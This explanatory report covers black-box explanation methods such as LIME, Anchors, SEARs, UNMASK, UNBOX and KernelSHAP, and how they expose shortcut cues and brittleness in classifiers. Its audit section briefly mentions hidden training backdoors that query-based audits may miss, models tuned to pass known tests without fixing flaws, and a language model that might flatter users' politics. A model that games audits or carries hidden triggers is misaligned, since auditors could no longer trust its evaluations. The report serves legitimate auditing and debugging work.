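# Black-box explanation methods for finding failure modes in classifiers

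## Classifiers, superficial cues and black-box explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, film reviews into positive and negative, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today learn their sorting rule from labelled examples, and the rule is usually too large for anyone to read. Black-box explanation methods investigate what the rule depends on by submitting inputs, often altered copies of a real one, and observing how the outputs change. These methods can be used to justify a decision to the person it affects, such as a loan applicant. This report covers their use in finding failure modes, which are the recurring, describable ways in which a classifier goes wrong.

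For each input, a classifier returns either a label ("spam") or a score for every class, usually a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. With two classes, the label is the class whose score passes a threshold. Scores carry more information than labels, since a change to the input can lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the explanation method LIME, which can explain either the probability that an input belongs to a class or a 1 or 0 for whether it does. When there are more than two classes, LIME explains each one separately.

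### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers normally judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data kept out of training. This guards against memorisation, because a model that has merely stored its training examples will do badly on new ones. But developers usually get the held-out data by splitting one collection at random, so any regularity in the collection appears in both the training and held-out data. Some of these regularities are superficial cues (also called spurious cues or shortcuts), which are input features that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. A classifier that has learned such a cue gets the held-out examples right for the wrong reason, and its accuracy looks the same as if it had learned the task.

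In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same layout would not show which rule the network had learned, because each gives the right answer. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Revealing this takes pictures on which the rules give different answers, so a larger test set with the same layout would not have helped.

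Large real datasets can have the same fault. One collection that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors takes its 21,417 real articles from a single news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Simple classifiers reach an F1 of about 0.99 on held-out articles from this collection (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, and 1 is perfect). Verma then tested three models trained on these articles on LIAR, an independent collection of fact-checked claims. Given one false and one true claim, they ranked the false one as more likely fake only 54 to 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. LIAR consists of short statements rather than full articles, so the change of format may explain part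 of the drop. When a simple linear model was trained and tested on different news topics within the original collection, its ranking of articles worsened much less.

Verma deleted the agency's name, along with duplicate articles and a topic field that gave the label away, and F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, F1 was 0.926. The remaining signal was house style, which is spread faintly through the whole text. A method that explains a prediction by listing a few words can expose "Reuters", but it has no good way to express a style.

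A cue in the data is a flaw in the model only if the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on the dataset may or may not use the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten candidate cues on two language models trained on the same data, and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

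In medical images too, the cues available in the data may differ from the cues a model uses. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) blanked out the lungs in chest X-rays and trained networks on what was left. These networks still detected five chest conditions at rates well above chance, so the rest of the image holds information about the diagnosis, but this doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses it. The paper therefore also tested networks trained on whole images. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. Some of the cues outside the lungs may not be superficial, since an enlarged heart, for instance, lies partly outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can show beyond the edge of the mask.

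Whether a cue is superficial is a judgement about the task, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* describes a University of Warwick study of models that predict mutations from microscope images of tumours. A model meant to detect mutations in the gene BRAF may instead pick up microsatellite instability, a different property of the tumour that often occurs alongside them. A pathologist would consider that property meaningful, but the model's accuracy fell substantially within groups of patients who all had the same value of such a property. A doctor would need the BRAF answer itself for those patients.

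### Answers that change with the wording

A classifier can also fail by changing its answer when only the wording of the input changes. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), treats this brittleness as a separate problem from the difficulty of seeing what a model relies on. Ribeiro contrasts it with fooling an image classifier by adding noise too faint to see. Such noise rarely occurs outside a deliberate attack, whereas people often phrase the same thought in different ways.

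Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for simple replacement rules that keep the meaning of a text but flip the prediction. In a classifier of film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" turned 2% of the correct predictions into errors, and replacing "is" with "was" turned 4%. A system that answers questions about pictures gave a different colour for the same tray when "color" in the question was changed to "colour". Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal these errors for much the same reason that it doesn't reveal reliance on superficial cues. The test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences and share their habits of phrasing, which in the tray example probably include American spelling.

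Recognising a superficial cue requires some idea of what ought to matter for the task, whereas recognising brittleness requires only knowing that two texts mean the same thing, not which label is correct. In practice the two failure modes overlap. In the printed examples, changing "movie" to "film" turns negative predictions positive, and the reverse change turns positive ones negative. The model seems to have learned "film" as a faint sign of praise, so the rewording has probably uncovered a superficial cue. It is harder to explain in this way why a reading-comprehension model in the same paper lost 3% of its correct answers when the questions ended in two question marks.

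### A toy classifier

The following classifier is invented, loosely after a real one that relied on words from the headers of newsgroup messages. It sorts posts into Atheism and Christianity. Take a post that contains the words "Posting", "Host" and "God". Let P be 1 if "Posting" is present and 0 if it is not, and let H do the same for "Host". The score for Atheism is

f = 0.2 + 0.5P + 0.2PH

and the label is Atheism when f exceeds 0.5, otherwise Christianity. "God" does not appear in the formula. Three words that can each be present or absent make eight combinations:

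| "Posting" | "Host" | f without "God" | f with "God" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Christianity |
| absent | present | 0.2 | 0.2 | Christianity |
| present | absent | 0.7 | 0.7 | Atheism |
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.9 | Atheism |

The two middle columns are identical, so the only one of the three words related to religion has no effect on the result. "Posting" alone decides the label. "Host" raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9, but only when "Posting" is also present, and it never changes the label. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell that "Host" has any effect.

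Suppose every Atheism post in a collection has "Posting" in its header and no Christianity post contains the word. The toy classifier then has a held-out accuracy of 100%. Without the headers, every post gets a score of 0.2 and the label Christianity, which is right half the time if the classes are of equal size. The classifier is also brittle, because the label flips if a mail program writes "Posted" instead of "Posting".

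### The vocabulary of black-box explanation

The table took eight queries, where a query is one input submitted to the model for a prediction. Seven of the eight inputs are perturbations of the original post, meaning copies changed to see how the prediction responds. Trying every combination is possible with three words, but a post with 200 different words has about 10^60 combinations, so practical methods work from a sample. Methods differ in how they handle a removed word. LIME leaves a gap, while the later method in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) fills it with a similar word of the same part of speech, so that the altered text still reads as a sentence.

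The three present-or-absent entries are the toy's interpretable representation, meaning the human-readable parts used to state an explanation, whatever features the model itself uses. Many text classifiers first turn words into long lists of numbers, but an explanation can still use the words. For images, the parts are usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A list of patches can't explain that label, because every patch has the tint.

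A local explanation describes a model's prediction for one input, while a global explanation describes its behaviour in general. Deleting "Host" from the full post lowers the toy's score by 0.2, but deleting it from a post that lacks "Posting" changes nothing. Each result is correct for its own post and would mislead a reader who applied it to the other. A global explanation of the toy's labels is that it chooses Atheism exactly when "Posting" is present. Real models can seldom be explained so briefly. One can train a small decision tree to imitate a whole neural network, but Ribeiro and colleagues object that its users cannot tell where the imitation is good.

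A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution. In the toy classifier, deleting "Posting" from the full post lowers the score by 0.7 and deleting "Host" lowers it by 0.2, but deleting both lowers it by only 0.7, not 0.9. The term 0.2PH needs both words, so deleting them one at a time counts it twice, and any attribution needs a rule for dividing it between them. One common way to get the numbers is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, usually around a single input. The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it matches what the model does. An explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. For example, one that gave "God" as the main reason for the toy classifier's score would look reassuring but be false.

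A method is model-agnostic if it applies to any classifier. A method that needs only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, meets this condition. Ribeiro argues for this restriction because it lets a team compare two quite different models through explanations of the same form, and replace a model without teaching its users a new kind of explanation. The drawback is the large number of queries. Ribeiro also grants that there is a good case for using a simple, readable model when it is as accurate as an opaque one.

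### From LIME to automated search

Much of the work on these methods goes back to Marco Tulio Ribeiro, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and two advisers, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh. LIME (2016) deletes parts of one input at random and fits a simple linear surrogate to the resulting scores. In 2018 the three published Anchors, which looks for a short rule that is enough to keep a prediction the same, and SEARs, which are replacement rules that expose brittleness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, which borrows behavioural testing from software engineering. People list the abilities a language model ought to have and write many small tests for each. This depends on someone thinking of the right test. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, a large language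 model proposes the tests and a person selects and organises them. Methods from other research groups in 2026 automate more of the search. In UNMASK, a language model suggests superficial cues as small executable checks, and the system edits each cue out of real examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs no dataset. A language model writes a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier's score for the picture guides the next description, until the words characterise a whole class.

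## What access black-box debugging needs, and what inspecting internals adds

What a tester can learn about a classifier depends partly on what its owner shares. At minimum, the tester gets a label for each query. Some interfaces also return class scores. Many methods also need realistic sample inputs to alter. A tester who has the training data can count how often each feature appears with each label. A tester who has the model itself can compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each number in the input changes. Full access also includes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input.

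In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "white-box" for access to gradients, weights and activations. They call access to training data, source code and documentation "outside-the-box", and treat it separately because an owner can share these without sharing the model, or the reverse. They class access to a language model's word probabilities as "grey-box", meaning limited internal access. Papers on classifiers usually treat class scores as ordinary output, so a method they call black-box may need scores that the most restrictive interfaces don't return.

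### The needs of six methods

None of the following methods needs gradients, weights or activations to find a flaw, but they differ in the outputs and data they use.

| Method | Output needed from each query | Data needed | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Score, or a 1 or 0 for the label | The input to explain | None |
| Anchors | Label | The input to explain, plus sample rows if the data is a table | For text, a measure of word similarity |
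| SEARs | Label | Sample inputs | A source of paraphrases |
| CheckList | Label, or score for some tests | None | People to write the tests |
| UNMASK | Score for each class | Labelled training data | Language models |
| UNBOX | Score for the class under study | None | A language model and an image generator |

Anchors can work from labels alone because it checks only whether the prediction stays the same when other parts of the input change. For tabular data, the tester also needs rows from a validation set, because Ribeiro and colleagues hold some columns fixed and fill in the others from those rows. They also look only for changed predictions when they search for SEARs. Most CheckList tests compare labels, though some check whether a score moves in the expected direction.

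UNMASK needs the most data. Its language model generates candidate cues from training examples without their labels, and a statistical test then uses the labels to find which cues are associated with which class. Ravuru and Srivastava also use the confirmed cues to repair the classifier. This step does require access to the model, because it retrains or alters part of the classifier.

### The query bill

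The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on how many altered copies of the input it submits and how long the model takes to classify each one. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in a timing example, so 100 explanations would require 500,000 queries. Explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, so 100 would take less than five minutes. For Inception, a large image network, one explanation took about 10 minutes, so 100 would take almost 17 hours.

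Computers have become faster since 2016, but a tester who queries someone else's model over the internet may also face charges and rate limits. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per call and allowed ten calls a second, the 500,000 calls would cost $500 and take about 14 hours.

The number of queries Anchors needs varies. It submits altered inputs until it can identify, with a chosen level of confidence, which candidate rule best preserves the prediction. This can take very many queries when two candidates are almost equally good, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest accepting a rougher comparison or limiting the number of queries.

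UNMASK can reuse one prediction per training example to screen every candidate cue, and it then needs one more prediction for each edited text. This count excludes calls to the language models that write and check the edits.

UNBOX studies a whole class at a time. Carnemolla and colleagues allow up to 1,000 steps per class, each with at least one query. A step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, mostly because the system generates text and a picture, so a class that uses every step takes a little over four hours. The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, and covering them all could take up to 174 days on the same equipment. The search stops early if the classifier gives the target label to ten generated pictures in a row, so many classes should take less time.

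### What happens without scores

Carnemolla and colleagues say that commercial vision services in 2026 return class probabilities but hide the architecture, weights, gradients and training data. That access is enough for UNBOX. Some language-model services return the probabilities of the most likely next words or word fragments, while others return only text. A tester who uses a text-only service to classify messages as "spam" or "not spam" gets a label but no score.

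Anchors and SEARs work just as well in that case. LIME still runs, but it learns only from altered copies that change the label. If a superficial cue raises a score from 0.90 to 0.99, deleting the cue will not change the label, and LIME cannot estimate the cue's effect from 5,000 identical labels. UNMASK would miss weak effects for the same reason. In its tests on sentence pairs, it counts a cue as used when removing the cue lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than 0.03, and a change of that size rarely changes the label.

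UNBOX needs the classifier's scores because labels alone can't guide its search. It starts from a picture of a random object, which usually scores very low for the target class, and it counts a score increase of 0.0001 as progress. With only labels, nearly every early attempt would get the same answer.

If a language model samples its words at random, the tester can partly get around this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 280 answers, and estimating one near 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about a million. An ordinary classifier gives the same label every time, so repeating a query adds no information.

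### Behaviour and mechanism

Queries show how a model behaves on the inputs that someone tried. The toy classifier of atheist and Christian posts illustrates the limit of this. Its score for Atheism was f = 0.2 + 0.5P + 0.2PH, where P and H record whether "Posting" and "Host" are present. Now take a second classifier with the score

g = f − 0.6PO

where O is 1 if the post contains "Organization" and 0 if it does not. The original post did not contain "Organization". Every copy made by deleting words also lacks it, so O is always 0 and the two classifiers return the same eight scores. Any method that works by deleting words from this post must explain both classifiers in the same way.

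Adding "Organization" to the full post lowers the second classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes its label to Christianity. A tester would discover this by explaining a post that happens to contain the word. Anchors might also reveal it, since the method replaces removed words with others. Someone who could read the formula would see the extra term without testing any inputs.

Two models can give the same output for every possible input but compute it differently. Black-box explanations of the two models are identical, and no user could tell them apart. The difference may still matter to the developer, because the models could respond differently to further training.

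Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. One common assumption is that the tested inputs are a random sample of those the model will receive. If 500,000 such inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 6 in a million. That bound does not apply to inputs from a different source, such as a new hospital or mail program, where superficial cues typically cause trouble.

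### Gradient maps, relevance maps and SpRAy

White-box methods are used to find the same flaws as black-box ones, and some produce similar-looking results. A gradient map colours each pixel of an image by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole map in one pass back through the network. A black-box tester could approximate the map by changing one number at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this would take 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image. But gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. If a cue has pushed a score close to its maximum, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the cue would change the label.

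Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score for a class among the input pixels by working backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 would pass back 0.6 and 0.3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

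A single relevance map can look reassuring simply because the image lacks the cue the classifier relies on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which examines many maps together. It computes a relevance map for each image in a large set and groups similar maps into clusters. A person then looks at each cluster and tries to work out what the model was using. In the best-known example from this work, a classifier labelled photographs "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

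SpRAy's clustering step doesn't require access to the model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) note that any attribution method could in theory supply the attribution maps it clusters. But LIME maps for 1,000 images would take 5 million queries. Delzer and Bender also got their best results from relevance values at the network's hidden layers, which a black-box tester cannot see.

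Their study gave SpRAy a hard test. They used five image tasks, each with a known superficial cue:

- **Squares:** the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue was the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling faces:** the cue was the opacity of a watermark.
- **Blond hair:** the cue was the person's gender.
- **Cancer in tissue samples:** the cue was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals.
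- **Ovarian follicles:** the task was to judge maturity, and the cue was size.

For every task except the last, they made two training collections of 1,000 images, in which at least one combination of class and cue appeared in only ten images. Including the unaltered follicle images, there were nine collections. In several cases, the networks learned the cues thoroughly. One network trained on tissue samples scored 99% on validation images with the same pattern as its training images, but 55.3% on a test set in which the cue was equally common in both classes.

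Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to sort the images by the cue. They got usable results for five of the nine collections. Sorting was almost perfect for the squares, but it failed for both versions of the hair task and for one version each of the smiling and cancer tasks. In the smiling version that they kept, SpRAy marked 30 of the unsmiling faces as having a strong watermark, but only six did.

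The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender because SpRAy's original success was finding a tag in the corner of horse pictures. One likely reason is that the horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every face in the new test had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Ten exceptions may also be too few to form a recognisable cluster. Some clusters followed features that the researchers had not planned, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind the faces. The researchers had to count these clusters as failures because they did not match the intended cue, but a tester looking for unknown flaws would have wanted to investigate them.

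A more serious problem is that the results relied heavily on human judgement. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have reached the same results. They also had full access to the networks, which were fairly small.

### Concepts, training examples and circuits

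Concept activation vectors suit a tester who already suspects a particular cue, such as a watermark. The tester collects images with and without it and records the activations at one layer of the network. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the vector v for "watermark". The sensitivity of the class score to the watermark is then

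S = ∇f · v

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. A positive S means that the score rises as the activations move towards "watermark". The images should all come from one class. Otherwise, as Delzer and Bender explain, the vector will mix the watermark with the features that properly distinguish the classes.

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data by estimating how the prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The calculation uses the training data together with gradients and second derivatives of the model's error. If the most influential examples behind a "horse" prediction all had a copyright tag, the tester would have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag.

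In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) search for cues without first suspecting a particular one. For each vision transformer they study (a common type of image network), they train a second network to reproduce part of its calculations with only a few features active at a time. People can recognise many of these features as things like wheels or windows. The second network's weights show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones, and the researchers call this map a concept circuit.

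To find superficial cues for a class, they take a late feature that strongly raises the class's score, then look for earlier features that connect strongly to it but are seldom active in pictures of that class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this search identified graffiti as a cue for "freight car" and a bird feeder as a cue for "hummingbird". Earlier research had found the same two cues by other means. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the method finds unknown cues or how many false leads it produces.

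The method comes close to reading a dependency directly from a model, but the weights alone identified dependencies poorly. In a check on 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten features ranked most important for each class with their average values. When they ranked features by weights alone, the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, fell from 0.60 to 0.48. When they also considered how often features were active together on real images, accuracy fell to 0.22, so this ranking was much better at identifying what the model depended on. The method therefore needs sample inputs as well as internals. It also captures only indirectly how the transformer combines information from different parts of an image, and a person still has to interpret the features.

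Internal access can also help repair a classifier. In a CLIP-based bird classifier that relied on the background, the same researchers disabled the features that seemed to represent land or water. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds shown against land, and fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds shown against land.

### How much access an audit needs

The model's owner often decides whether a tester can use white-box methods or only black-box ones. Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors should get more than query access. They write mainly about large generative models, but several of their arguments apply to classifiers. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. For example, they are likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training. An owner who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers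 to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test finds a failure, developers usually train the model on similar examples, which may leave the cause in place. Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box explanations are often misleading about cause and effect.

They also argue that internals can provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Their example is a language model that might adjust its answers to agree with its users' politics. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, it can hardly be doing this. Similarly, an auditor could train a second classifier on an X-ray classifier's activations to detect a hospital's marker in the images. If a capable second classifier fails, the first is probably not using the marker. Success would be much weaker evidence that the first does use it, because a network can encode a marker without using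 it in the diagnosis.

An auditor with white-box access can also send queries, so the extra access can only add to what they can do. It is less clear how much current tools gain from it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly. SpRAy's failures in 2026 suggest that smaller models are difficult to analyse too.

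*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes several advantages of black-box audits. The owner only has to reveal the system's outputs. Auditors can look for problems in advance by choosing new inputs, and their methods are model-agnostic. They also test the system as people will use it, including any filters the owner has placed around the model. Casper and colleagues see this as a drawback because queries cannot separate the model from its filters. A developer needs to know which part caused an error in order to fix it, though a customer deciding whether to use the service may not.

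UNBOX, which works from queries alone, did better than some white-box methods in parts of its evaluation. Both kinds of method can compare different models, but white-box methods often need more preparation. When Chen and colleagues compared three vision transformers, they needed a second network for each one before they could read its circuits.

The two positions are compatible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access "minimally necessary" for an informative audit, and leaves open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny, and want auditors to state what access they had. To address owners' fears of leaks, they suggest interfaces that run white-box tools on the owner's computers without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work on the owner's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or under confidentiality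 rules like those for financial auditors. Most current interfaces would need new features to support such audits, and Casper and colleagues say that how to design a flexible, thorough and secure one is an open research problem.

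## LIME and KernelSHAP: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME and KernelSHAP are two of the most widely used ways to get a feature attribution from queries alone. Both make altered copies of one input by switching parts of it on and off, record how the classifier's score changes, and fit a linear formula whose weights serve as the explanation. The methods differ mainly in how much each copy counts towards the fit, which can change the weights substantially.

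### LIME step by step

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction in six steps:

1. Split the input into interpretable parts, such as distinct words or image patches.
2. Make altered copies by switching off parts at random. A missing word leaves a gap, and a missing patch turns grey.
3. Submit each copy to the classifier and record the score for the class in question.
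4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Choose the K parts that best account for the scores, where K is the length of explanation the user wants.
6. Fit a linear formula to the scores, using only those K parts.

In symbols, x is the original input and z is an altered copy. The list z' describes the copy in terms of its parts, with a 1 for each part it keeps and a 0 for each part it lacks. The classifier's score for the copy is f(z). With d parts, the surrogate model is

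g(z') = w₀ + w₁z'₁ + w₂z'₂ + … + w_d z'_d

where w₁ to w_d are the weights of the parts and w₀, the intercept, is the surrogate's score when every part is off. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, Ω is zero if at most K weights differ from zero and infinite otherwise, so the limit on length is strict. L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the sampled copies:

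L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z'))²

The weight π_x(z) comes from an exponential kernel,

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small σ makes it fall quickly.

Finding the best K parts would take too long, since there are, for example, about 82 billion ways to choose 6 words out of 200. LIME therefore uses Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. A heavy penalty forces every weight to zero, and as the penalty is reduced, parts enter the formula a few at a time. LIME stops when K parts have entered, then refits those K by least squares without the penalty, which would otherwise make their weights too small.

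*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the released LIME program handles text. By default, the program makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, then deletes that many distinct words at random, along with all their repeats. The distance between a copy and the original depends only on the share of distinct words missing, so deleting "not" counts the same as deleting "the". The explanation is only loosely local, because at the default kernel width a copy that has lost half its distinct words still has a weight of 0.50. The weight falls to 0.02 for a copy that has lost nine-tenths of them.

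### The toy classifier by hand

For the toy classifier of atheist and Christian posts, f = 0.2 + 0.5P + 0.2PH, we can use all eight combinations of "Posting" (P), "Host" (H) and "God" instead of sampling.

Suppose first that all eight count equally. Each word is then present in half of the copies, and the other words are balanced between the two halves. In that case, the least-squares weight of a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

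- **"Posting":** (0.7 + 0.9)/2 − 0.2 = 0.6
- **"Host":** (0.2 + 0.9)/2 − (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.1
- **"God":** 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The average of all eight scores is 0.5, so the intercept is 0.5 − (0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.15. If the user had asked for only one word, Lasso would have kept "Posting", and the new fit would have been 0.2 + 0.6P.

As the kernel becomes very narrow, copies with one deletion count for far more than copies with two or three. The formula has four unknowns, so it can match the four scores from the full post and the three single deletions. The weights approach the effects of the single deletions (0.7, 0.2 and 0), and the intercept approaches 0. These effects count the joint term twice, so the fit predicts a score of 0 for a post with neither header word, but the real score is 0.2.

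The default width for text lies between these cases. With three words, it gives a weight of 0.76 to a copy missing one word, 0.24 to a copy missing two, and almost nothing to an empty copy. If each of the eight combinations appears once, the results are about 0.65, 0.15 and 0.00.

The program's sampling also alters the result, because it deletes at least one word from every new copy, so the full post hardly counts. Even with unlimited queries, the weights would settle near 0.62, 0.12 and −0.035, and "God" would appear to count slightly against Atheism. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that, with a wide kernel, such false weights are inversely proportional to the number of distinct words, so the problem mostly affects very short texts.

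### Why the answer depends on the kernel

With a narrow kernel, the simple model estimates the effect of deleting one word from this post, while with a wide kernel it estimates the word's average effect when many other words may be missing too. The two estimates agree if the classifier simply adds up the effects of words, which few classifiers do.

The difference matters most for superficial cues that come in groups, such as header words. For example, a classifier might give a score of 0.9 if the post contains "Posting" or "Host" or both, and 0.2 otherwise. Deleting just one of the words from a post that contains both does not change the score, so a very narrow kernel gives each word a coefficient of 0. Weighting all samples equally gives each a coefficient of 0.35. A tester who used only the narrow kernel would conclude that the classifier does not depend on the header.

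Changing the kernel width can reverse a weight's sign. In one document that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25 on the same scale. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

For tables, LIME divides each column into bins, by default four with equal numbers of training rows. A part is "on" if the altered row's value falls into the same bin as the original's. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of this procedure on a linear classifier with normally distributed data in *Explaining the Explainer*. With enough samples, each column's weight approaches a fixed multiple of the classifier's gradient with respect to that column, so columns the classifier does not use get a weight of 0.

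However, the multiple varies from column to column and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg tried the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with eight other columns that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave the first two columns weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function depends equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, the second column's weight disappeared. The width at which this happens depends on where the original value lies within its bin, so no single width is safe for every row. The follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), shows the same cancellation in a version very close to the released program.

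An extremely narrow kernel can reduce every feature's weight to zero. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data and got only zero weights at a width of 0.1. At that width, the only rows that count fall into the same bins as the original, so all their parts are "on" and the regression has no "off" parts to compare them with. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. A sensible precaution is to repeat an explanation at several widths and be wary of any feature that appears at only one.

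### Tests on classifiers that people can read

One way to check LIME is to apply it to a classifier whose reasons are known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with reviews of books and DVDs, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then asked LIME for ten words per review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews.

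The LIME paper also compares LIME with a greedy method that deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the label changes. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression because deleting one word from a tree's input often doesn't change the prediction. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can still detect influential words.

The test conditions suited LIME, though. The classifiers used the presence of individual words, which is what LIME switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues made 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the program's default, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation. The test measured only whether the right words appeared in the list, not their weights or the number of wrong words. It shows that LIME can find the words a classifier depends on when there are only a few. Such words are a common kind of superficial cue,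 but there are others.

Mardaoui and Garreau's theory supports this result. If a classifier returns 1 when a word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME's weights settle at 1 for that word and 0 for the rest. For small decision trees based on the presence of words, the words in the tree get large weights and the others get weights near zero. The theory also shows that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages many trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

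### KernelSHAP: the same regression with another kernel

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce a linear formula of the same kind. They proposed three requirements for its weights:

- **Local accuracy:** the formula must give exactly the classifier's score for the original input.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the original must get a weight of 0.
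- **Consistency:** if the classifier changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, the part's weight must not fall.

LIME's fits don't always meet the first requirement. With equal weights, the toy surrogate gives the full post 0.85 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of weights, the Shapley values, meets all three requirements. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

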